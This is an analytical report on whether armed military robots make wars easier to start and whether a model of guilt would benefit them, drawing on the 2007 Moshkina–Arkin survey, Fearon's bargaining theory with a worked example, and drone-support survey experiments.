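# Would military robots make wars easier to start, and would emotions such as guilt benefit a military robot?

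## The two questions and the 2007 survey that asked both

A military robot is an unmanned machine, steered by a person or by software, that armed forces use for scouting, guarding, carrying or killing. Since the 2000s, researchers have asked two questions about armed robots. Would states go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers? And would a machine behave better in battle if its designers gave it a working model of guilt or some other emotion?

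The philosopher Robert Sparrow expressed the first worry in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010). He saw the military's enthusiasm for robots as a perverse result of the success of anti-war movements. Governments had struggled to keep public support once dead soldiers came home, and they could see unmanned systems as a way to fight long wars abroad without losing that support. The question about guilt came from engineering. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Ronald Arkin reported to the US Army Research Office on a three-year project at Georgia Tech to build an artificial "conscience" for armed robots. He hoped such machines might act more humanely than people do under the stress of combat, and one of the things he tried was a program modelled on guilt.

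### Remote control and autonomy

A remotely piloted drone is an unmanned aircraft whose weapons a distant human operator aims and fires. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. In philosophy, the word "autonomous" suggests free will and moral agency, but roboticists mean much less by it. In a later essay, Arkin describes their meaning as the ability to pick out and engage a target without further human help after a human has assigned the task.

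Remotely piloted drones are now ordinary equipment. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) counted 48 states operating armed medium-altitude drones in March 2025. These are large, reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Kuwait and Croatia have since received theirs, and Turkey alone has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since the start of 2021, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). Those counts exclude the small, cheap aircraft that dive onto a target and explode. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line in Ukraine increasingly held by machines. Small drones matter a great deal there, and many of them keep a human firmly in control. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable, which leaves the enemy no radio signal to jam, make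 up 70% of those the Ukrainian National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

Autonomy is the other answer to jamming, but its progress is harder to judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress updated in March, describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development and adds that US policy does not forbid them. The policy calls for human judgment in the decision to deploy a weapon, which may then operate on its own, according to a separate Congressional Research Service note (2026). Ukraine has gone furthest in public. In August 2026 its state marketplace for military technology offered 46 drone systems that use AI, including modules that recognise targets and steer the drone through its final approach, and the defence ministry wanted such software on every drone at the front, according to ForUA's *AI Has Begun to Control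 Drones on the Battlefield*. In September, the news agency UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) judged that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator. Yet Martyshchenko's *Found It, Hit It*, for Radio Svoboda, reported on drones that find and strike targets without an operator. Both accounts can be true if the software mostly completes attacks that a person began, which falls short of an autonomous weapon as defined above, while a smaller number of systems find and strike targets on their own. No treaty specifically governs these weapons. A UN conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. The United States and Russia opposed the mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *'You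 cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026).

The difference between the two kinds of machine matters more for the question about guilt than for the question about starting wars. A government can spare its own soldiers by using either kind. Goxho (2026) uses the term "remote warfare" for fighting at a distance through drones, proxies and partner forces while staying insulated from the consequences, and nothing in that description requires the drone to choose its own targets. But there is less reason to give a machine a model of guilt when a human operator aims and fires, because the operator can already feel guilty.

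### War, its rules and moral emotions

The threshold for war is how much a leader must expect to gain, or how grave a threat must be, before the leader chooses force over the alternatives. To say that robots make wars easier to start is to say that they lower this threshold. This describes a tendency, so it allows that some leaders with large robot forces may never use them and that other leaders will start wars without robots.

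The moral and legal rules of war fall into two sets. Jus ad bellum covers when a state may go to war. Jus in bello covers how a war may be fought, including whom soldiers may attack and how much harm to civilians they may accept in doing so. A state can follow one set and break the other, as when a country defending itself against invasion bombs civilians. The worry that robots would make wars easier to start falls mostly under jus ad bellum, and the hope that a robot would benefit from guilt falls under jus in bello.

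A moral emotion is one tied to the interests of other people or to moral rules. Guilt, shame and compassion are the usual examples. Fear is usually about oneself, so it is not a moral emotion in this sense, though it affects how soldiers behave. Anger is harder to classify, because a soldier may be angry at an atrocity or merely at the enemy.

### How Moshkina and Arkin found their respondents

Arkin began his army project with an opinion survey, which he ran with Lilia Moshkina, a graduate student in his laboratory. They believed it was the first formal survey of its kind. Its last two substantive questions, which appeared on the same page, were the two this report considers.

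*Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, a 2007 technical report by Moshkina and Arkin, gives the full results. They could not afford to mail questionnaires to a random sample, so after a pilot with twenty people they ran the survey online and advertised it. Roboticists were the easiest to reach. Moshkina and Arkin placed announcements in the newsletter and magazine of the main professional society for robotics, handed out leaflets at two research conferences and at RoboCup, a robot football tournament, and posted to robotics newsgroups. To reach everyone else, they relied on discussion groups on sites such as MySpace and Yahoo, press coverage in the *Economist*, *Der Spiegel* and *Military History Magazine*, student officers at Georgia Tech, and Arkin's talks. Most participants had to request a personal link, which stopped them from answering twice.

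By the time the survey closed in October 2007, 634 people had asked for a link. Invitations reached 618 of them, and 504 responded. Moshkina and Arkin also wrote directly to 268 state and federal legislators from Georgia and Oregon and got 13 replies. Of the 517 responses, 430 were complete enough to use. Most of the other respondents stopped either immediately after the consent form or when they reached the questions about when it is acceptable to use soldiers and robots. Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject had put these people off. If so, the usable responses left out some of the people who were most uncomfortable with armed robots.

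They sorted the 430 respondents by self-reported experience. Of these, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, while 116 had none of these and counted as the general public. The numbers add up to more than 430 because the groups overlap. Among the roboticists, 27% (about 63 people) also had military experience and 16% (about 37) had policymaking experience, so roughly half of the "military" respondents and slightly more than half of the "policymakers" were also roboticists.

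The sample as a whole was 89% male. More than 40% were in their twenties, 55% had grown up in the United States, and 86% had a positive or very positive attitude towards robots.

### The answers on starting wars

The report shows its questionnaire only as screenshots, but the wording appears in a companion paper on the roboticists, which Moshkina and Arkin also titled *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. They asked whether it would become "harder or easier for humans to start wars" if armed forces used military robots in battle, and by how much. Respondents chose one of five answers or declined to give an opinion.

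| Answer (%) | All | Roboticists | Military | Policymakers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much easier | 41 | 41 | 33 | 28 | 48 |
| Easier | 28 | 26 | 29 | 33 | 26 |
| Neither | 23 | 27 | 33 | 33 | 15 |
| Harder | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Much harder | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Adding the top two rows gives 69% of the whole sample, 74% of the public, 67% of the roboticists, 62% of the military and 61% of the policymakers. Almost nobody in any group expected robots to make wars harder to start. The groups differed on whether robots would have any effect. A third of the respondents with military or policymaking experience thought they would not, compared with 15% of the public. The public was also much more certain, with 48% choosing the strongest answer, compared with 28% of policymakers.

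Moshkina and Arkin offered an explanation based on an earlier question, in which 79% of respondents had named saving soldiers' lives as a significant benefit of robots. If people expect fewer deaths in a war, the war may be easier to begin. This is plausible, and Sparrow described the same mechanism. But Moshkina and Arkin did not ask respondents for their reasons. Somebody who answered "much easier" might have been thinking of money, secrecy, or machines that start shooting by accident.

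The question about starting wars also refers to "military robots" without saying which kind. Arkin and Moshkina's *Lethality and Autonomous Robots* gives the definitions that respondents saw. A "robot acting as an extension of a human soldier" is under a person's direct authority, including over lethal force. An "autonomous robot" needs no direct human involvement after it is assigned a mission and can decide for itself to kill. Respondents treated the two differently when the survey asked about them separately. Averaged over several kinds of operation, 68% accepted that a human soldier may take life within the laws of war, 56% accepted it of a robot under a soldier's control, and 33% accepted it of an autonomous robot. The question about starting wars did not separate the two kinds, so the 69% cannot be divided between fear of remote control and fear of autonomy.

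### The answers on emotions

The emotions question began "If it were possible for a military robot to have emotions" and listed five emotions. Respondents said how far they agreed that each emotion "could be beneficial for it to have". The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Emotion (% agreeing) | All | Roboticists | Military | Policymakers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
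| Sympathy | 59 | 59 | 50 | 58 | 65 |
| Guilt | 49 | 49 | 40 | 42 | 54 |
| Fear | 36 | 39 | 36 | 39 | 29 |
| Happiness | 28 | 31 | 26 | 28 | 22 |
| Anger | 11 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

Sympathy and guilt, the two clearly moral emotions, were the top two in every group, although policymakers rated guilt only slightly above fear. The public was the most favourable group towards these two and the least favourable towards the other three, which suggests that these respondents had a particular kind of robot in mind and were not simply for or against the idea of a machine with feelings. Anger was the only emotion that most people rejected, with 75% disagreeing.

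Respondents were divided on whether guilt could benefit a military robot. A third of all respondents disagreed that it could. Among those with military experience, 42% disagreed and 40% agreed. An unusually large number of people, 7.5% on average across the five emotions, gave no opinion, which Moshkina and Arkin took as a sign that respondents found the question hard.

They concluded that people may be open to emotions that would make robots "more humane and more responsible for their actions". Other answers in the survey fit that conclusion. Two thirds of respondents wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical. But respondents were split on whether the robot is to blame when it kills someone in error while acting autonomously. 41% held it significantly or very significantly responsible,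 and another 41% held it not responsible at all.

Still, people can agree that something "could" be beneficial if it were possible without believing that it is possible or likely to help. The question also didn't say what guilt in a robot would be. One respondent may have imagined a machine that feels remorse, and another a counter that goes up after a mistake and makes the machine more cautious. Arkin's later program was much closer to the counter.

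### The roboticists in closer detail

Moshkina and Arkin ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, because they thought that group was closest to a representative sample of its profession. They used analysis of variance, a standard test of whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce. A low p-value means a difference that large would rarely appear in random samples if there were no real difference.

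Answers to the war question ranged from 1 (much harder) to 5 (much easier). Roboticists who had grown up in the United States averaged 3.8, and those from elsewhere 4.3 (p < 0.001). Those with at least some experience of firearms averaged 3.9, against 4.2 for those with little or none (p < 0.023). The more religious or spiritual also averaged 3.9, against 4.2 for the less so (p < 0.01). All of these averages are on the "easier" side of the midpoint. The tests looked at each trait separately, so they cannot show which one matters. Roboticists raised in the United States may well be more likely to have used firearms and to be religious or spiritual, so all three results could reflect the same underlying difference.

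The emotions scale ran the opposite way, from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement. Sympathy averaged 2.5, guilt 2.8, fear 3.2, happiness 3.3 and anger 4.2, and all differed reliably from one another except fear and happiness. The average for guilt was only just on the favourable side of neutral. Roboticists raised in the United States were less favourable towards emotions in general (3.4 against 3.0), specifically towards sympathy, guilt and fear. Those with firearms experience were less favourable by the same margin, specifically towards sympathy, guilt and happiness. Religious or spiritual feeling made no difference to answers about emotions.

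### What the survey can support

Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged that their survey missed people without internet access and people who did not read the magazines or newsgroups that announced it, and that those who did hear of it chose whether to answer. They therefore treated the comparison between groups as descriptive, but made an exception for roboticists that is only partly convincing. They could fairly assume that roboticists were online and had seen an announcement, but roboticists still chose whether to answer. Those with strong feelings about killer robots were presumably more likely to respond than those who never think about them, and a p-value does not correct for that bias.

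The percentages therefore do not estimate what Americans, soldiers or legislators believed in 2007. The gaps between groups are even less reliable. Even in a random sample of 69 people, a figure of 61% would have a margin of error of nearly twelve points either way, and policymakers and the public differ by only thirteen points on the war question.

The sample can show that the worry about easier wars was common among people interested in the subject, and not only among those hostile to the technology. Most respondents liked robots, and more than half had worked on them. Such a group might have been expected to play down a political danger of its own field, but two thirds of the roboticists agreed that military robots would make wars easier to start.

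The respondents were forecasting how governments behave, though few can have had any part in a decision to go to war. Even the policymakers had only reported some policymaking experience, and Moshkina and Arkin had looked for them partly in state legislatures, which do not decide on wars. There was also little experience to learn from, because armed unmanned systems had only recently reached Iraq, Afghanistan, the border of the Palestinian territories and the Korean demilitarised zone. Since all 430 respondents were relying on the same few facts, their agreement adds little evidence that they were right. Evidence about war has to come from how leaders act when they have such machines and when they don't.

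Public opinion can affect whether a war starts, because leaders who fear losing public support may hold back. That effect depends on whether citizens would support a particular use of force carried out by robots, and later experimenters asked people this directly. Citizens' predictions about whether robots would make wars easier to start are a poor substitute. The emotions question has a similar limit. Nobody in 2007 had seen a robot with a model of guilt fight, so the 49% could report only their reaction to the idea.

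The two questions also concern different agents. The first is about the people who decide whether to go to war, including presidents, ministers, generals, and the voters and legislators they answer to. Robots matter to this question because they change what those people stand to lose by going to war, and a robot's inner workings matter only if they affect those losses. The second is about the machine that fights once those people have decided. Making a robot behave better can even make war easier to start, since a robot that reliably spared civilians would remove one of a government's reasons for staying at peace.

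## How lower costs could make leaders readier to fight

Moshkina and Arkin guessed that their respondents expected easier wars because they expected fewer deaths. That guess contains several separate claims:

1. A state sends robots to do work that its soldiers would otherwise do.
2. Fewer of its own soldiers die.
3. The public objects less to the war.
4. Leaders pay a lower political price for choosing force.
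5. Leaders choose force more often.

Any of these claims can be true while the next one is false.

### The casualty argument since Kant

The core of the argument is older than robots. In his 1795 sketch *On Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant argued that republics would be slow to go to war. He used "republic" to mean a representative government that keeps its executive separate from its legislature. Such a government needs its citizens' consent to go to war, and they will hesitate to give it because they would have to do the fighting, pay for the war out of their own property, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunting during a war, so he can start one for petty reasons, "as if it were a sort of pleasant outing".

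Robots remove only one of the burdens on Kant's list. Citizens no longer have to fight in person, but they still have to pay for the war and, if the enemy can reach them, rebuild afterwards. Kant also wanted to forbid states from borrowing for their foreign quarrels, because credit gave rulers an "easy way of engaging in war". Borrowing lets rulers start a war and pay for it later, much as robots let them start one with less loss of life.

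Kant thought that securing peace required citizens reluctant to go to war, a voluntary league of states, and respect for the human rights of foreigners, and he saw these three conditions as connected, as Kleingeld explains in *Kant's theory of peace*. So someone who accepts Kant's whole theory can expect robots to weaken one restraint on war and still think that others would hold.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote in *Killing Made Easy* that "body-bag politics" had been a major restraint on American military action since the Vietnam War. He argued that if no bodies came home, citizens would care far less about wars abroad, except for the expense. The "Dover test", named after the air force base in Delaware where the coffins of American soldiers arrive, is how badly military deaths damage a government's chances of re-election. Sharkey thought a government that fought with robots would find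 the test much easier to pass. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2019) similarly argued that every decision to put troops in danger is politically damaging, and that autonomous weapons reduce the damage.

The philosopher Peter Asaro was more concerned with persuasion. He argued in 2008 that robots would help political leaders win an unwilling nation's support for a war, as Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) report in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*. He thought this mattered most in democracies, where leaders depend on public support. A promise that few soldiers will die helps leaders gain that support, even if it later turns out to be false.

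In a later interview, *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro discussed the United States' use of armed drones in Pakistan, a country with which it was not at war. He argued that without drones it would have needed Pakistan's open consent, or would have had to extend the Afghan war across the border or risk losing pilots and commandos in secret raids. With drones, Pakistani officials could criticise the strikes in public while their government appeared to tolerate them. Asaro called this a policy of political expediency. The example supports the claim that drones make a small, deniable use of force available, which a government may use often without starting what its citizens would call a war. This is slightly different from the claim that drones make wars easier to start, because the United States was not choosing between peace with Pakistan and invading it.

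Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons reduce the domestic backlash when a strong state wages a war of aggression against a much weaker one. Between states of similar strength, they expect more "low intensity" conflicts, any of which could grow into a larger war. They assume a favourable case in which the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. The danger remains in that case, and they think it grows as the weapons improve, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers. Each war might then kill fewer people, but total deaths could rise because there would be more wars. Their main proposal is to ban states from deploying autonomous weapons without a meaningful human presence on the same battlefield.

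Like Sharkey and Asaro, Simmons-Edler and colleagues give reasons to expect more wars, but they do not estimate how many more. Those reasons are only as strong as the steps connecting robots to leaders' choices.

### Where the argument could fail

Robots do not always replace soldiers. Sharkey reports that the US Army sent three armed ground robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq in June 2007, but as far as he could tell, they never fought. According to one explanation, the gun on one of them had begun to move when it should not have. American special forces joked that Taliban fighters would tip such a robot over and take its gun. Thousands of unarmed ground robots did reach the war zones, up from 150 in 2004. They saved lives, but they mostly dealt with roadside bombs and searched caves and buildings rather than taking over the infantry's work.

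Progress in the air was much faster. The Predator drone had flown 250,000 hours by June 2007 and passed a million in 2010. If robots lowered the threshold for war in those years, they probably did so mostly for operations a state could carry out from the air, and much less for invasions and occupations. That difference may be shrinking now that machines hold more of the front line in Ukraine.

Replacing some soldiers also may not save many lives if the enemy has robots too. Both armies in the Ukraine war use drones on an enormous scale, and both still lose many soldiers, many of them to drones. The casualty argument is strongest when only one side can fight from a safe distance. Sharkey expected that advantage not to last, because other countries would copy the technology.

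Even if fewer soldiers die, the public may have other reasons to object to a war. Sharkey mentions the expense. People may also think the war is illegal or pointless, or be appalled by what it does to foreign civilians. Robots may also shift the danger from soldiers to other people. Sharkey cites the suggestion that a country fighting a "risk-free" war exposes its own civilians to more terrorism, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker states to turn to terrorism and assassination when they have no enemy soldiers to kill. Citizens who foresaw this would have another reason to oppose the war. But the threat of terrorism probably restrains leaders less than soldiers' deaths do, because coffins arrive during the war and are obviously connected to it, while a terrorist attack may come years later or not at all.

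The public can also object only to what it knows about. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that fewer people on the battlefield means fewer witnesses, which makes it harder for journalists and civilian officials to find out what is happening. Leaders might then face less opposition even if citizens cared about the war as much as before.

A government may stay at peace because it fears defeat, nuclear retaliation or economic ruin, rather than the deaths of its soldiers. Being able to replace some infantry with robots will not change such a government's mind. Robots should matter most in disputes where a leader already wants to use force and is deterred mainly by the likely deaths of soldiers.

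### Leaders who do not answer to voters

Kant's argument seems to imply that robots would change little in a dictatorship. If a ruler does not suffer when his soldiers die, he gains little by sparing them. By the same argument, robots would make republics behave more like the monarchies that Kant criticised.

Asaro argues in an interview that even the most ruthless tyranny must keep its people's interests sufficiently aligned with its own. Rulers need recruits who will turn up and officers who will obey, and they can lose both if casualties are heavy. A robot army would make rulers less dependent on these people. Asaro warns that it could let a smaller group dominate a larger territory, or commit genocide with fewer human collaborators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that machines that can replace troops could threaten representative government at home.

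So robots might remove a restraint on dictators as well. A dictator would worry less about mutiny, draft evasion or a coup, while a democratic leader would worry less about voters. The strength of the effect on dictators will depend on how much a regime needs willing soldiers and how many people it still needs to build, maintain and command the machines. Asaro does not try to measure this effect.

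### Why two states should normally prefer a deal

Even if robots reduce what leaders lose by going to war, leaders will not necessarily fight more often, because both sides can avoid those losses by settling. The political scientist James Fearon made this the starting point of *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

In Fearon's example, two players try to agree on how to divide $100. If they fail, each can pay $20 to fight, with a 50% chance of winning the whole amount. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, minus the $20). Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each player more than that, such as $50 each or $35 and $65, is better for both than fighting.

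More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, the first state's chance of winning is p, and each state has its own cost of war. The first state will accept any share above p minus its own cost. The second will accept any deal that gives the first state less than p plus the second state's cost. The deals between those limits form the bargaining range, whose width is the sum of the two costs.

The chance of winning affects where the bargaining range lies but not how wide it is. A stronger state can insist on a better deal, but this gives neither side a reason to fight. The IGCC (2025), a University of California institute on global conflict, states as a general lesson of the bargaining approach that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

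This result depends on three assumptions, which Fearon thinks are usually reasonable. The states must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share of the same average value. And they must be able to divide the prize, or make up the difference with money or concessions on another issue.

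Lower costs narrow the range of splits that both players prefer to fighting. If fighting costs each player $5 instead of $20, fighting is worth $45 to each, and only splits that give each player between $45 and $55 are better for both. If only the first player's cost falls to $5, the first player will accept no less than $45, while the second will still accept $30. The range is then $25 wide, and the remaining deals are on average better for the player with the lower cost.

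But as long as fighting costs something, there is still a range of deals that both states would prefer to war, so lower costs alone cannot explain why two rational states would fight. Something must also stop them from finding or keeping a deal.

Fearon's article concerns states that act as single, rational decision-makers. He sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others bear the costs, although he considers that explanation "very important empirically". His model can easily include such leaders if its costs are those of the leader who decides. Kant's monarch would then have a cost close to zero and little reason to seek a settlement, even though his subjects might gain a great deal from one.

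### How a narrow range makes mistakes more dangerous

When fighting costs less, a smaller amount of shared overconfidence can lead to war. Suppose both players in the $100 example are overconfident. If fighting costs each player $20, a deal is possible as long as each believes its chance of winning is below 70%. If fighting costs each player $5, no deal is possible once each puts its chance above 55%.

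A prize that is hard to divide creates a similar problem. Suppose the players can split the money only 40–60 or 60–40. When fighting costs $20, both players prefer either split to war. When it costs $5, whoever would get $40 prefers to fight, because fighting leaves them with $45 on average. Fearon accepts that low costs and bad luck could cause a rational war in this way, though he doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible.

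He puts more weight on private information. A state knows more than its rivals about its own forces and how much it is willing to suffer. It could share this knowledge to avoid a war, but it also has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal, so its rivals have reason to doubt it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight.

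Robots could make this worse because rival states can count tanks in a satellite photograph but cannot judge target-recognition software from one. Fearon also notes that a threat is more convincing when it is costly to make, and gives the examples of mobilising troops and supporting them in a foreign country. Sending drones risks fewer lives, so it may reveal less about how willing a government is to fight.

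Fearon's other main cause of war is a promise that the other side cannot trust. A rising state may offer to be moderate, but nothing will force it to keep its word once it is stronger. A declining state may therefore prefer to attack now, and the cost of fighting is one deterrent. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested a version of this problem in a laboratory. One player made an offer, and the other could accept it or fight. The odds of winning then shifted towards the player making the offers, and the two bargained again. High fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars, at least after some kinds of opening offer. The players were not national leaders, but their behaviour is direct evidence that the cost of fighting can affect whether people fight when a deal is possible.

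### A worked example

A simple version of Fearon's model can show how much costs might matter when one side is unsure about the other. The example is ours, and its numbers do not describe any real war.

An attacker and a defender dispute a prize worth 1. Both sides know that the attacker would win a war with probability p. War would cost the attacker an amount a and the defender an amount c. The defender knows c, but the attacker knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C. The attacker makes one demand, and the defender either accepts it or fights.

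The attacker demands p + d, where p is its chance of winning and d is the amount it asks for beyond that. A defender who accepts keeps 1 − p − d, while one who fights gets 1 − p − c on average. The defender therefore fights when c is smaller than d, which happens with probability d/C.

The attacker gets p + d if the defender accepts, and p − a on average if the defender fights. Its average result is

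(1 − d/C)(p + d) + (d/C)(p − a) = p + d − d(d + a)/C.

If the attacker raises d slightly, the term d grows at a rate of 1, and the amount subtracted grows at a rate of (2d + a)/C. The best demand is where these two rates are equal, which gives d = (C − a)/2. Dividing by C gives the chance of war:

**chance of war = (1 − a/C)/2**

The formula holds when a is smaller than C. If a is C or more, the attacker asks only for p, and there is no war. The formula also requires that the attacker's best demand, p + d, is no larger than the whole prize. In the model, both sides care only about their average result, and the attacker cannot make a second offer or learn anything from what the defender says. Real diplomacy is less rigid, but Fearon's appendix has a more general proof in which the defender's cost can follow many other patterns. The risk of war is still above zero in that proof once the attacker's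 own cost is low enough.

| What changes | Attacker's cost (a) | Defender's highest possible cost (C) | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Only the attacker's cost falls | 0.05 | 0.40 | 44% |
| Both costs halve | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Only the defender's costs fall | 0.20 | 0.25 | 10% |

When only the attacker's cost of war falls, the attacker demands more because a refusal would do it less harm. If the two sides are equally strong, its best demand rises from 0.6 of the prize to 0.675. Most defenders still give in, so some of the harm comes from more successful bullying, which a count of wars would not include. Averaged over all outcomes, including peaceful ones, the attacker's expected cost of war falls from 0.05 to about 0.02 even though it fights more wars, while the defender's roughly triples, from about 0.013 to 0.038.

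Even if war cost the attacker nothing, the chance of war in this example would rise only to 50%, because the attacker would rather have a concession than a fight.

Robots on the defending side can have the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, the attacker can no longer hope that war would be very costly for the defender, so it asks for less and the chance of war falls to 10%. When both sides' costs halve, the two changes cancel out.

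### Who has the robots, and what each side knows

The reassuring results in the last two rows depend on a lower C reducing both the defender's costs and the attacker's uncertainty about them. Robots might reduce the costs without reducing the uncertainty.

Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, make it possible to separate the two. They studied trade and asked what happens when both sides know that a war would destroy a benefit of a certain size. One of their examples has the same starting point as the table, but in dollars. The two sides have even odds of winning a $100 prize, and war would cost the side making the offer $20 and the other side between $0 and $40. The chance of war is 25%. If each side would also lose $10 of trade, the chance falls to zero. A loss that both sides foresee makes war less likely, whichever side would suffer it.

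The same reasoning applies in reverse when robots remove a known loss. Suppose the defender's cost lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the attacker's is 0.2. The chance of war is then 12.5%. If robots reduce the defender's cost by exactly 0.1, the attacker's uncertainty does not change, but the chance of war doubles to 25%. If robots also reduce the attacker's cost by 0.1, it rises to 37.5%. So giving robots to both sides, or only to the defender, is not automatically safe.

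Which case is more realistic depends on why the attacker is uncertain about how much a war would harm the defender. If it doesn't know how many deaths the defender's public would tolerate, robots that keep deaths low reduce its uncertainty by making that tolerance matter less. But if the robots are new and secret, the attacker may be less sure than before.

The model therefore supports Simmons-Edler and colleagues' warning about one side having robots more strongly than their warning about both sides having them. A state that can attack with robots has a reason to demand more and accept a greater risk of war if its opponent's costs have not changed. When both states have robots, the risk could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how much each side's costs fall and whether its rival can tell how much they have fallen.

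## Experiments on public support for using force

Political scientists have used survey experiments to test whether people object less to an attack when their own country's soldiers are not at risk. Each person reads one of several versions of an invented news story and then says how much they support the attack it describes. The researchers assign the versions at random, so the groups should be alike on average. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, a difference between the stories caused it.

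In the summer of 2012, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh recruited 1,248 Americans over the internet to read about a planned American attack on terrorist training camps in Yemen and rate their support for it on a four-point scale. In the basic version, drones would carry out the attack, success was likely, and no American soldiers or civilians would die. Each of the other three versions made one thing worse, describing either a raid with about 25 American military casualties, a drone strike that would probably fail, or a drone strike that would kill civilians.

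The basic version had the most support. Support fell by a statistically significant amount in all three other cases: least when the strike was likely to fail, more when Americans would be killed or wounded, and most when civilians would die. Wakeman (2012), in *Public Opinion on the Use of Force*, drew attention to the civilian result, which had also surprised Walsh. He took it to mean that respondents valued foreign civilians' lives at least as much as those of American troops. But a fair comparison would need the same number of deaths in both groups, and "casualties" normally includes the wounded.

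The raid version also changed two things at once by replacing drones with soldiers and telling readers how many of them would be hit. Governments rarely announce expected losses before an attack, and they usually hope to have none. The experiment therefore shows how people react to near-certain casualties, and it probably exaggerates how much support a government would gain by sending drones instead of troops.

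### How much the choice of weapon matters

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, compared how the choice of weapon and other details of an attack affect people's support for it. The polling firm YouGov recruited a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Each respondent imagined being the secretary of defense and chose one proposed attack from each of five pairs. The proposals listed the weapon, the target, the aim, the chance of success, the risk to civilians and the view of an ally or international body, all of which varied at random. The table shows how much some of these details changed the probability that a respondent would choose an attack.

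| Change in the proposed attack | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ground troops instead of a drone | −7 |
| Crewed aircraft instead of a drone | −1 (could be chance) |
| Moderate instead of low risk to civilians | −4 |
| High instead of low risk to civilians | −16 |
| Moderate instead of low chance of success | +12 |
| High instead of low chance of success | +18 |
| Protecting oil shipments instead of denying al-Qaeda a safe haven | −11 |
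| Killing a commander instead of low-level fighters | +8 |

People preferred drones to ground troops, but a high risk to civilians and a high chance of success each had more than twice as much effect. In their conclusion, Walsh and Schulzke say drones had about as much effect as likely success and civilian casualties. The figures support this only for a small change in the risk to civilians. Republicans rated the attacks higher than Democrats did, averaging 4.7 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but the two parties preferred drones to ground troops by similar margins.

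When people must choose between two attacks, their answers show which one they prefer, but cannot show that drones make people more willing to attack at all, because even those who opposed both had to pick one.

Another experiment in the book let respondents reject the attack altogether. They read that al-Qaeda had bases in Yemen and that the United States planned to strike them with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. They rated the plan from 1 ("definitely do not carry out attack") to 7 ("definitely carry out attack"). Walsh and Schulzke registered their method of analysis in advance and ran the experiment twice, once with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and once with 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

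Many people in every group supported the attack. In the representative sample, the odds of giving a higher rating were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. If half of the public would back a drone strike, this means about 42% would back the same attack by paratroopers. The Mechanical Turk results imply a fall from 50% to about 39%.

The 28% figure comes from an analysis that adjusts for age, party and other traits. Without that adjustment, the reduction in the representative sample was 21% and no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The Mechanical Turk sample gave clearer evidence of an effect in the same direction, but its members were younger, better educated and more likely to be Democrats than Americans overall.

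### Why crewed aircraft did almost as well

Respondents in both samples supported air strikes by crewed aircraft about as much as drone strikes. If the danger to soldiers explains why people prefer drones to ground troops, support for crewed aircraft should have fallen between the two. Walsh and Schulzke attribute the similar support to decades of American control of the air. The United States has lost few pilots in recent wars, so the public may regard any attack from the air as fairly safe.

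That explanation is incomplete. Walsh and Schulzke asked the people who had compared pairs of attacks to estimate the danger to American personnel. These participants rated air strikes as much riskier than drone strikes, but were almost as willing to choose air strikes. Perhaps people accept a small risk to a few pilots. They may also dislike something about ground troops besides the likely deaths, such as the prospect of a long occupation.

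In either case, armed drones probably changed American opinion less than their critics feared, because the United States could already attack weaker enemies from the air with few losses. Robots that replaced infantry might change it more. These experiments cannot show how much more, because none described an invasion by robots.

### What readers may infer from the weapon

Naming a weapon can change what readers believe about the conflict. Those who read that drones will attack may suppose that the area is too dangerous for soldiers, while those who read about paratroopers may expect a longer war or assume that the government would risk soldiers only for an important cause. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effect of keeping soldiers safe with the effects of these other beliefs. The comparison could overstate the effect of safety if paratroopers make readers expect a longer war,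 or understate it if they make the cause seem important.

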